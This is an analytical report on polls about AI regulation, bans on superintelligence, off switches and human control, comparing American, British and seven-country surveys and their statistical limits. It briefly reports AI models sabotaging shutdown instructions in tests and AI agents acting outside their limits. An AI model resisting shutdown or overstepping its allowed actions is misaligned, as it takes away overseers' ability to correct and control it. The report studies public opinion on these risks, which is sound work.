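| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 10% |

Acquiescence will have inflated all three figures. The institute did not test opposite versions of the statements, so nobody can calculate a correction. But the bias would have to be very large to eliminate the majority on smarter-than-human AI. The midpoint method that Hill and Roberts used would put agreement below 50% only if fewer than 18% of people rejected the opposite statement.

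The second statement combines a claim about risk with a demand for action, so people who accepted only one part couldn't say so. The off-switch statement is simpler, but it leaves out the cost and how the switch would work. The AI Policy Institute describes several mechanisms, including controlling the chips needed to run advanced AI, withdrawing access to a model, and cutting a data centre's power. These differ greatly in cost and in who would control the switch.

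Support for an off switch is evidence of how people want companies and governments to control AI, but not much evidence of whether they want superintelligence built, because both supporters of a ban and enthusiasts for superintelligence could want an off switch. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a similarly broad finding from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC: 8 in 10 Americans wanted AI kept under human control.

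The statement about smarter-than-human AI amounts to a conditional prohibition, so it does bear on whether to build such AI. In the same poll, 82% agreed with the statement, but only 21% chose a ban over standards, while 66% preferred standards. At least 48% of respondents must therefore have agreed with the statement and also preferred standards to a ban (82 + 66 − 100), since almost exactly the same people answered both questions (1,005 and 1,007 respectively).

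The answers these 48% gave may be consistent. The statement was about AI smarter than humans, whereas the ban covered any AI more powerful than today's, including a slightly better chatbot released next year.

The standards option also required guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. Some respondents may have seen this option as the way to put the statement into practice. The statement covers only what companies "should" do, so others may have thought that companies should wait but that the law should not force them to.

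### When standards amount to a prohibition

The standards option did not specify when a company would have to show that its guardrails work, who would judge the evidence, or what would happen if it could not. These details determine whether standards differ from a conditional prohibition.

A rule that requires developers to test a finished model and repair its faults is an ordinary safety standard, because development continues. A rule that requires a regulator's approval before release is a conditional prohibition on release, but the company can still build the model and use it internally. A rule that requires a developer to show it can control a model before training it is a conditional prohibition on building the model, even if lawmakers call it a safety standard.

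The institute has used similar labels for different rules. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, taken soon after the Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024, presented four approaches ranging from a pause to free development. The most popular, with 80%, required safety measures and allowed a model's release only after a government board had certified it. The June 2026 option mentioned neither a board nor certification. Some people must also have backed more than one approach in the earlier poll, because 24% preferred self-regulation and the two figures add up to 104%, so the 80% is not a share of first choices.

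For superintelligence, strict standards and a conditional prohibition could have the same result. If the law requires guardrails that prevent a system from evading human control, and nobody knows how to build them for a superintelligence, nobody can legally build a superintelligence. A law requiring a guaranteed off switch could have the same effect, because in some tests AI models have sabotaged instructions to shut down. The two policies differ much more for less capable systems, because standards would let companies keep improving AI whose risks they know how to manage, while the institute's ban would not.

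The 66% who chose standards over a ban may therefore include people who want very strict rules and people who want light ones. The poll doesn't show how many would still favour standards if strict enforcement stopped development.

### What the margin of error implies

The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. For a simple random sample of 1,007 people it would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1007}}\approx 3.1\text{ points}$$

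The larger figure implies a design effect of about 1.85, which is (4.2/3.1)² calculated with unrounded numbers. The poll of 1,007 people is therefore only as precise as a simple random sample of about 545 (1,007/1.85).

Uneven weights explain the loss. About 18% of the respondents had not voted in 2024 or weren't sure, and weighting reduced them to about 5% of the total. Only 55 respondents were Hispanic, so the institute had to count each of them about twice to bring the group to 11%. Much of the extra weight therefore goes to a few people, whose quirks have more influence on the result.

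A bigger sample does not guarantee more precision. The 2024 poll with four approaches had 1,481 respondents and a margin of error of 5 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 385. The AI Policy Institute's first poll, for which YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters, had a reported margin of 3.3 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 880 (AI Policy Institute, 2023).

The main results of the June 2026 poll are far too lopsided for this to matter, but comparisons between groups are less certain. If the weights were equally uneven within each party, the margin of error would be about 7 points for Democrats or Republicans alone and about 10 for the difference between them. The 17-point gap between the parties on choosing a ban over no regulation is clearly larger than that, but the 8-point gap on choosing a ban over standards could be due to chance.

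The margin of error does not account for any bias in the opt-in panels. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions with the same wording, and the results were close. But YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so both samples could be biased in the same direction.

### How strong is the demand for a prohibition?

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". Its director, Daniel Colson, had drawn a similar conclusion from the institute's polls two years earlier. He told TIME that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option, distrusted giving industry free rein, and wanted "some third way".

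The fall from 63% to 21% supports this interpretation. The interpretation also suits the institute, which promotes mandatory guardrails and wrote the questions. In *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* (2023), the institute says it wants to use public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

But respondents' preference for a ban over no regulation is as real as their preference for standards over a ban. Which matters more depends on the policies lawmakers are likely to adopt. The 21% figure is more useful if Congress can pass effective standards. If standards fail or prove unenforceable, the remaining choice may be closer to the one in which 63% chose the ban.

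The 82% who would make companies demonstrate control first are better evidence of support for the Statement on Superintelligence, because that question concerned smarter-than-human AI and set a condition similar to the Statement's. The 21% who backed the institute's ban are a poor measure of support for the Statement's policy, because the ban was much broader. A broad ban also did badly in a March 2023 Public First poll listed by AI Impacts, in which 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

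An earlier poll by the institute did ask about superintelligence. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the institute in September 2023, and PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Another 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. The headline adds that voters wanted to prevent it from "ever" being achieved, but the article also describes the question as about "delaying" it, which is a different goal.

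The 63% figures from 2023 and 2026 measure support for different things, so they do not show that opinion stayed the same. The 2023 figure is support for making prevention a goal of regulation, with no competing policy reported. The 2026 figure is support for a temporary ban on all more powerful AI when the only alternative was no regulation.

In the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64% wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, at least for now, but safety standards were not among the options. The AI Policy Institute's poll offered standards, but only as an alternative to a much broader ban. Neither poll asked respondents to choose between standards and a prohibition that applies only to superintelligence. If a poll offered both, support for the prohibition could be anywhere between 21% and 64%, or outside that range if respondents also heard about each policy's downsides.

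## The seven-country experiment: safety, innovation and who should regulate

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 and published the results in July 2026. They asked people what AI rules should aim for, who should write them and whether they should be national or international. Overall, people preferred rules that promote safety to rules that promote innovation. The experiment can't show how many of them would ban superintelligence, because it offered only different kinds of regulation, whereas the AI Policy Institute offered American voters a ban as one of three policies. UK polls have asked about a ban more directly, though a campaign group paid for the main ones.

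### What respondents saw

The survey firm Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people from its online panels in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The introduction described AI as technology that lets machines do things that usually need human intelligence, such as guiding cars or analysing medical data. It did not mention superintelligence.

Each person then compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A short text before each set described benefits and risks, such as higher productivity and the loss of many jobs for the workplace. The proposals varied at random in three features.

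| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the rules | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they apply | National level | International level |

People picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and could not reject both. They also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

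### How to calculate a marginal mean

Lundgren and Tallberg report their results as marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose, whatever their other features were. Suppose one person makes these five choices, which omit the national or international level for simplicity.

| Pair | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, government | Innovation, government | Proposal 1 |
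| 2 | Innovation, firms | Safety, firms | Proposal 2 |
| 3 | Safety, firms | Innovation, government | Proposal 2 |
| 4 | Safety, firms | Safety, government | Proposal 2 |
| 5 | Innovation, government | Innovation, firms | Proposal 1 |

Five of the ten proposals aim for safety, and the person chose three of them, so the marginal mean for safety is 60%. The person chose two of the five that aim for innovation, which gives 40%. The same choices give 80% for government and 20% for firms, so this person cares more about who writes the rules than about what the rules are for.

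The 20-point gap between safety and innovation understates how often safety won when the two competed. In pairs 4 and 5, both proposals had the same purpose, so that purpose won whichever proposal was chosen. In the three pairs where the purposes differed, safety won twice, or 67% of the time.

In the real experiment, three features with two versions each gave eight possible proposals, and no pair contained two identical ones. Each proposal could therefore meet seven others, three of which had the same purpose. This makes it possible to convert a gap between marginal means into the share of direct contests that safety won:

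$$\text{share won} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{7}{8}\times\text{gap}$$

### Safety mattered most

Across the seven countries, safety led innovation by about 12 points. By the formula above, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time when the two proposals had different purposes. Government led firms by about 3 points, and international rules led national rules by about the same margin, so each was chosen in 53% of direct comparisons.

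The preference for safety was similar for the workplace (12 points), policing (12) and warfare (14). The other preferences varied more by area. People had no clear preference between government and firms for workplace rules, but favoured government by 5 points for policing and 3 for warfare. They favoured international rules by 5 points for warfare and about 2 points for the other two areas.

Even the preference for safety over innovation was modest. It was only slightly larger than the preference for the proposal shown on the left, which people chose 56% of the time. This does not bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often on both sides, but it suggests that many people had no strong view about the proposals or did not read them closely. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

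The average ratings were also close together, at about 4.8 out of 7 for the most popular combination (international safety rules written by governments) and 4.5 for the least popular (national innovation rules written by firms), based on Lundgren and Tallberg's regression. Both are above 4, the neutral point, so on average people mildly supported every kind of regulation they saw.

### Differences between countries

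The table shows the gap in percentage points between the marginal means for each feature. A negative number means that people preferred the alternative.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| US | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | 7.0 |
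| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, but the weighted results do not establish this for China or India, where the gap falls just short of significance. The gap in both countries is significant only without the survey weights.

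The result for China is more precise than the result for India. The 95% confidence interval for China runs from about −0.2 to 2.7 points, so any preference for safety there is very small. The interval for India runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points, partly because only 5% of the Indian sample had little education, so weighting counted some people up to 17 times. As a result, the 2,060 Indian respondents are only about as informative as a simple random sample of 300. More than half of them also failed the attention check, which would tend to hide a real preference. Inattention is a less likely explanation for the Chinese result, since 69% of respondents in China passed, more than in the UK or the US.

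Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development. Development alone can't be the reason, because people in Brazil and South Africa, which are also middle-income countries, clearly preferred safety. A large AI sector can't be enough either, since the US has one. The combination might matter, but only two of the seven countries have it. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, which could explain their result more directly.

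### National or international rules

A ban on superintelligence in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to build it, so public support for international rules matters. China and the US, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries in the experiment where respondents did not prefer international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, but only by about 54 to 46 when the proposals differed on this feature. Americans had no clear preference.

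A survey by the research organisation RAND seems to show more American enthusiasm for cooperation. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of private firms and the US government.

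The two findings are compatible. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so the combined figure doesn't show that most people wanted an international body. The questions also differed, since RAND asked who should run the systems and Lundgren and Tallberg asked where rules should apply. People can trust a partnership of several countries to operate a powerful AI without wanting those countries to write their workplace rules.

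Rivalry with China influenced the answers to RAND's question. Seventy-two percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at least that high. People more worried about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Those who thought it more important to monitor the most capable AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

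British support for international AI regulation depends on the alternative offered. In an October 2023 YouGov poll, 78% of British respondents supported a global watchdog to regulate AI development, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, British respondents chose international over national rules only about 53% of the time in direct comparisons. Many people who welcome a global regulator may be nearly as happy with a national one.

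### Who preferred safety most

People preferred safety most strongly if they saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly in the area under discussion. Perceived risk also predicts support for restriction in the United States, and this result extends that finding to a more varied set of countries.

Part of the pattern may reflect differences between countries, because Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all respondents before comparing the groups. Optimistic Chinese respondents, who barely preferred safety, would make up more of the low-risk group than of the high-risk group. A separate analysis avoids this problem by comparing people within the same country on whether they agree that AI requires regulation. Agreement averaged 5.3 out of 7 across the sample, and people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher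 than otherwise similar people who saw it as an opportunity.

But people who called AI neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation less than those who saw an opportunity. They may have cared less about the subject, or picked the middle of every scale to finish sooner. Many people who want AI regulated don't think it is more dangerous than useful. The overall correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11, compared with 0.6 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI in the AIMS survey. This is probably partly because regulation appeals even to people who like AI, while support for slowing it comes mainly from people who don't.

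Left–right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences. The measure covered economic views, such as whether incomes should be more equal and businesses publicly owned. Party loyalty can influence opinion even when these views don't, so this finding doesn't contradict the gap between Democrats and Republicans on a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

Social position mattered more. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, while its preference for regulation by government rather than firms was 8.6 points larger. The people most likely to write AI policy may therefore care less than the public about safety, but more about having government rather than companies set the rules.

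In the seven-country survey, people who correctly answered three questions about AI preferred safety about as much as everyone else. In the Future of Life Institute survey, high scorers on a knowledge test were more cautious than low scorers. However, the three questions in the seven-country survey were easier and less closely tied to losing control of AI; one asked respondents to recognise Anthropic as an AI company.

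### Why the experiment can't measure support for a ban

Lundgren and Tallberg write that "the question is no longer whether AI should be governed, but how". They are comparing regulating AI with leaving it unregulated, not asking whether anyone should build superintelligence. A ban would be one way of governing AI, but none of their proposals included one.

In each of two hypothetical towns of 100 people, 61 people choose the safety proposal whenever the purposes differ, and 39 choose the innovation proposal. The towns have the same marginal means, even if support for banning superintelligence is 61% in one, where everyone who chooses safety also wants a ban, and zero in the other.

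The 39 who choose innovation could also want a ban. Someone may want better AI tools for police and offices but no machines that surpass humans. And a person who chooses safety may want only stricter testing of facial recognition.

The ratings let people oppose both proposals in a pair, but they don't solve the problem, because a low rating might come from someone who wants no regulation or from someone who thinks the regulation is too weak. Adding a ban as a fourth feature would show how much it raised or lowered a proposal's chance of being chosen, but not how many people want one. To measure that, the survey would need a direct question about whether to build superintelligence.

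Sargent and colleagues left out the same option in a survey about systems much closer to superintelligence. When they asked how important it was to monitor AI that can "rival or exceed human levels of capability", 78% of respondents rated it at least 6 out of 10. But in their next question, about who should operate increasingly capable systems, they took for granted that someone would develop them. They interpret "none of the above" mainly as having no opinion. Some people who chose it may have trusted nobody with such systems, or not wanted them to exist, and the question could not distinguish between these views.

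### What British polls ask about superintelligence

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has commissioned polls that do cover preventing it. It reports that 60% of British respondents in YouGov's October 2023 poll thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. A month earlier, 63% of American voters polled by YouGov said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

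YouGov ran another survey for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, with 2,344 UK adults. The table combines figures from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) and Perrigo's TIME article *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025). The descriptions in the table summarize the questions.

| Policy | Support |
|---|---|
| Requiring developers to prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
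| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the UK's AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Prohibiting AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| A licensing regime | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that can repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |

Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI was the least popular policy in the table, though a majority still supported it. At least 15% of respondents would prohibit AI that can escape but not AI that is smarter than humans, so some people object more to dangerous behaviour than to high intelligence. "Halting the quick development" could mean either stopping development or slowing it down, so the 73% figure does not necessarily measure support for a ban.

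Since 87% supported proof of safety before release and 60% supported a prohibition on smarter-than-human AI, at least 47% must have supported both. ControlAI does not report which policy respondents would choose if they could have only one. In the only comparison in its summary, respondents preferred government supervision to the existing unregulated approach. Support for a prohibition might fall if safety standards were the alternative, as in the AI Policy Institute's American poll.

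In another British poll, only 21% of UK adults considered trying to create a superintelligence a good idea, according to *2024 state of ai uk* (2024). Some of the other 79% may have been neutral or unsure rather than opposed. When told that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence, 40% of respondents said they had not known.

The UK also had the strongest preference for safety of the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, so its support for a prohibition is a poor guide to opinion in China or India.

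ControlAI has a direct interest in the British results. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. Bills like this one, introduced by individual members without government backing, very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the proposed ban in September 2026, but the government said it was not the right approach.

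## Slow down or stop: US national polls in autumn 2026

In September 2026, four pollsters asked Americans how far they wanted to restrict AI. More people wanted to slow its development than to stop it, and most voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

AI had been in the news all summer. Companies disclosed cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted outside their limits, and in September researchers resigned and issued public warnings. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promised to slow work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). President Trump resisted a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

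### The four polls

CBS News published its poll on 18 September. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that had run the Future of Life Institute's survey a year earlier, polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of the month.

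The table draws on CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, the Quinnipiac University Poll, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Slowing or stopping AI development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | What US AI companies should do (four options) | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated |
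| Quinnipiac | Requiring independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | Government action to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Bryson Gillette | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | Human control over superintelligent AI, if someone built it | 61% expect little or none |

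Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, and AP-NORC draws its respondents from a panel that NORC recruits at random. Most earlier polls on restricting AI used opt-in panels, and neither Quinnipiac nor AP-NORC campaigns on AI, so their polls are a useful check on the earlier results.

Because Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and Bryson Gillette polled within days of one another, differences between their results are more likely to come from wording and sampling than from the news. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC finished polling before 29 September, when Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures, so their results don't reflect reactions to that agreement.

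### How a "slow" option draws support from "stop"

Quinnipiac asked people which of four options came closest to their own thinking. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop and 47% wanted them to slow down, a total of 77%. The other 23% picked one of the two remaining options or gave no answer.

Some of the 47% who chose "slow" would presumably rather see development stop than continue at its current pace. Without a "slow" option, they would have had to choose between those two. If the 30% who chose "stop" kept that answer and none of the 23% switched to it, support for stopping could be anywhere from 30% to 77%. It would become a majority if just over 20 of the 47 points moved to "stop".

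Earlier polls suggest that the shift could be large. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety, but the question didn't offer slower development as an option. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to safety standards. The difference between Quinnipiac's 30% and the earlier 64% could come entirely from the options offered, so it does not necessarily mean that Americans have lost interest in stopping AI.

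Quinnipiac's "stop" option was also fairly mild, closer to a conditional pause than to a ban on superintelligence. The stop would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which is a lower bar than proof that they are safe. The option covered "powerful AI systems", a broader category than superintelligence, and described what companies should do without mentioning a law. Some people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence may have thought it too weak or too broad.

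People who choose the "slow" option may want anything from a few extra weeks of testing before each release to a ten-year delay. CBS News' summary, that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, doesn't specify how much either. None of these questions concerned a specific law, unlike the Data for Progress question about a bill to ban superintelligence.

Not everyone who was afraid of AI wanted to stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even if everyone who chose "stop" was among this 73%, at least 43% of adults were concerned but did not choose "stop". At least 8% were very concerned and did not choose it.

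### Standards "even if it slows down AI development"

Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% were in favour. Mentioning a drawback would normally be expected to reduce support, and the AI Policy Institute's three pairings had not included one.

But a slowdown is a drawback only to people who like the current pace, and 77% of the same sample wanted companies to slow down or stop. At least 63% of adults must have both supported the standards and wanted slower development or none (86 + 77 − 100), so the warning described something they wanted. A harder test would mention a drawback that most people mind, such as delayed medical treatments or the loss of the US lead over China.

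Claims Journal reports that 81% of respondents to the poll thought safety should come before innovation, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least 46% therefore wanted both to stay ahead and to slow down or stop. Some of them may believe the US lead is big enough to survive a slowdown, or hope that China would slow down too. Others may not have noticed the conflict, since neither question mentioned it.

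At least 16% of adults, more than half of those who would stop development, supported both a stop and standards. These positions are compatible because standards could set the terms on which development resumes.

### What "too fast" measures

AP-NORC's 64% is lower than the 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Quinnipiac's options mentioned safety and powerful systems, while AP-NORC asked about AI technology in general. People who are content with the spread of chatbots and photo editors may still want companies to take more care with the most powerful models.

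Someone can also dislike AI without objecting to its speed. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque who fears that AI will make people lazy and weaken personal connections. She expects it to keep progressing whatever happens, "so the speed doesn't really bother me". Her answer to AP-NORC's question would put her in the same group as people who are content.

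In February, 63% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a May poll described by YouGov (2026), 71% said much the same. AP-NORC's later figure of 64% falls within that range, so these polls provide no evidence that the summer's incidents made more people think AI was moving too fast.

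They are also poor evidence against it, because the answer options differed. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone took a position.

| Answer | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | |

These results are consistent with no change in opinion if nearly all of Pew's unsure respondents would have said "about right" or "too slow" when pressed. But if they would have split like everyone else, Pew's figure for "too fast" would have been 75%, which would mean that concern about the pace had fallen by about 11 points since February. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

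The gap between the parties varied more. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, the shares were 71% and 66%. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have reassured some Republicans between the two polls. But the polls differed in wording and sampling, and Democrats were already more worried in March, when a Quinnipiac University poll found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI.

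### Opposition to building superintelligence

Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as a system that would outdo people in almost every area, from science to strategy and persuasion. This is close to the definition researchers usually use, and much narrower than "powerful AI" or "AI technology". The poll's finding that 58% opposed companies building it is therefore the best evidence in these four polls of public opinion on superintelligence.

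A year earlier, 64% of adults in the firm's survey for the Future of Life Institute wanted a prohibition, at least for now. The 6-point difference does not show a trend, because the surveys differed. The 2025 survey covered all adults and offered several positions, including development only once developers could make superhuman AI safe. The 2026 survey covered registered voters and reported the share opposed to companies building it. Someone who would accept superintelligence in twenty years, with proof of safety, could reasonably have answered the 2026 question either way.

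Most voters probably leaned towards opposition, but not all of the 58% who said they were opposed necessarily supported a permanent ban. In 2025, only 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If views were similar in 2026 and everyone in that group said they were opposed, the other 28 points came from people who would accept superhuman AI on some terms or had no settled position.

The question was also specifically about companies. Some people may object to private firms owning such a system but accept a government or international project, while others object to anyone building it.

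The 61% who expected humans to keep little or no control were answering a separate question, about what would happen if someone built superintelligent AI. At least 19% of voters both expected this loss of control and opposed building it, and the true overlap is probably much larger. The closeness of the two totals doesn't show that loss of control was the reason for the opposition, since voters could also object to a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed its owner.

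In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is weaker evidence of whether people want superintelligence, because both supporters and opponents of a ban could favor human control, just as both could favor an off switch.

In AP-NORC's poll, people clearly gave human control a higher priority than promoting innovation or competing with China. Only about half gave promoting innovation the same importance rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

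### Misuse, distrust and jobs

Although the summer's incidents involved AI agents, 52% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

The 33% includes only people who ranked autonomous AI as the bigger danger, not everyone who fears it, since many worried about both dangers. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about misuse. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 40% had that concern but did not rank autonomous AI as the bigger danger (73 − 33).

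People who fear misuse of AI may support very different policies, depending on who they think will misuse it. Someone worried about criminals may want companies to check their customers and block dangerous requests, which doesn't require limiting how intelligent AI becomes. Someone worried about governments or the companies themselves may want nobody to have superintelligence. In the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 65% said that concentrating power in the creator of superintelligence was a good reason not to build it. Quinnipiac's question referred only to "humans", so its results don't show whose misuse respondents feared.

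Most of Quinnipiac's respondents distrusted the leaders of AI companies: 45% had no trust in them at all and 29% had not much, 74% in total. Only 3% had a lot. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Quinnipiac's lower figure does not show that trust has improved, because a person may trust an executive to run a company but not to write its rules.

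At least 44% of adults distrusted the leaders but did not want companies to stop (74 − 30). Many people seem to see distrust as a reason for outside supervision. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a July survey of 1,690 adults, in which 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. The survey also found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

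A power to block risky systems could amount to a ban on superintelligence, as could strict safety standards. The power to block may suit people who distrust companies but have no firm view on whether superintelligence should exist, because it leaves that decision to someone else.

Adults in AP-NORC's poll were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control, and members of both parties largely agreed on the two goals. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control how AI would develop.

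The two concerns call for different policies. A self-driving truck that obeys every instruction still replaces the driver, so proof that AI can be controlled wouldn't protect his job. A ban on superintelligence might not protect it either, because driving a truck doesn't require superintelligence. People who say AI is moving too fast because of jobs may want retraining or limits on automation more than a ban or proof of control.

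Fewer people worry about losing their own job. In March, Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked more broadly about losing a job or some working hours in a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. Of all adults, 28% were worried, which is about 40% of those who had a job.

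### Did opinion change over the summer?

Answering this requires asking the same question before and after the incidents, and few pollsters had done that. The table shows questions that Quinnipiac and Pew had asked at least twice by September 2026.

| Question | 2025 | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% | 53% |
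| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56% | 70% | |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69% | 74% | |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50% | 52% | |
| Opposed to an AI data centre in the community (Quinnipiac) | | 65% | 72% |

The large rise in pessimism came before the summer. The share expecting more harm than good from AI in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. It then fell by 2 points by September, well within the margin of error of about 5 points for the change between those two polls.

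Questions about daily life are a poor measure of how people reacted to the incidents, though. Someone who reads about agents hacking a company may become much more worried about catastrophe without changing her mind about how AI will affect her daily life. A repeated question about human survival or loss of control would be better, but Quinnipiac's March poll asked only about concern in general. In that poll, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with the 73% who were concerned in September that it could threaten human survival. This difference doesn't show that concern fell, because the September question described a much worse outcome.

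Opposition to local data centres did rise by 7 points between March and September, but this probably has little to do with superintelligence. In March, opponents cited electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%). However, Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so people who opposed a data centre because they feared the AI it would run could not say so.

The share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly also fell, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). It had risen slowly over the previous two years and was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

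### Young and old

AP-NORC found more concern about AI among adults under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. But in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, older voters were the most likely to choose a ban over no regulation. Both results can be true, because people can be more concerned about AI and still be less willing to restrict it. Polls on the six-month pause showed this pattern among young adults in April 2023.

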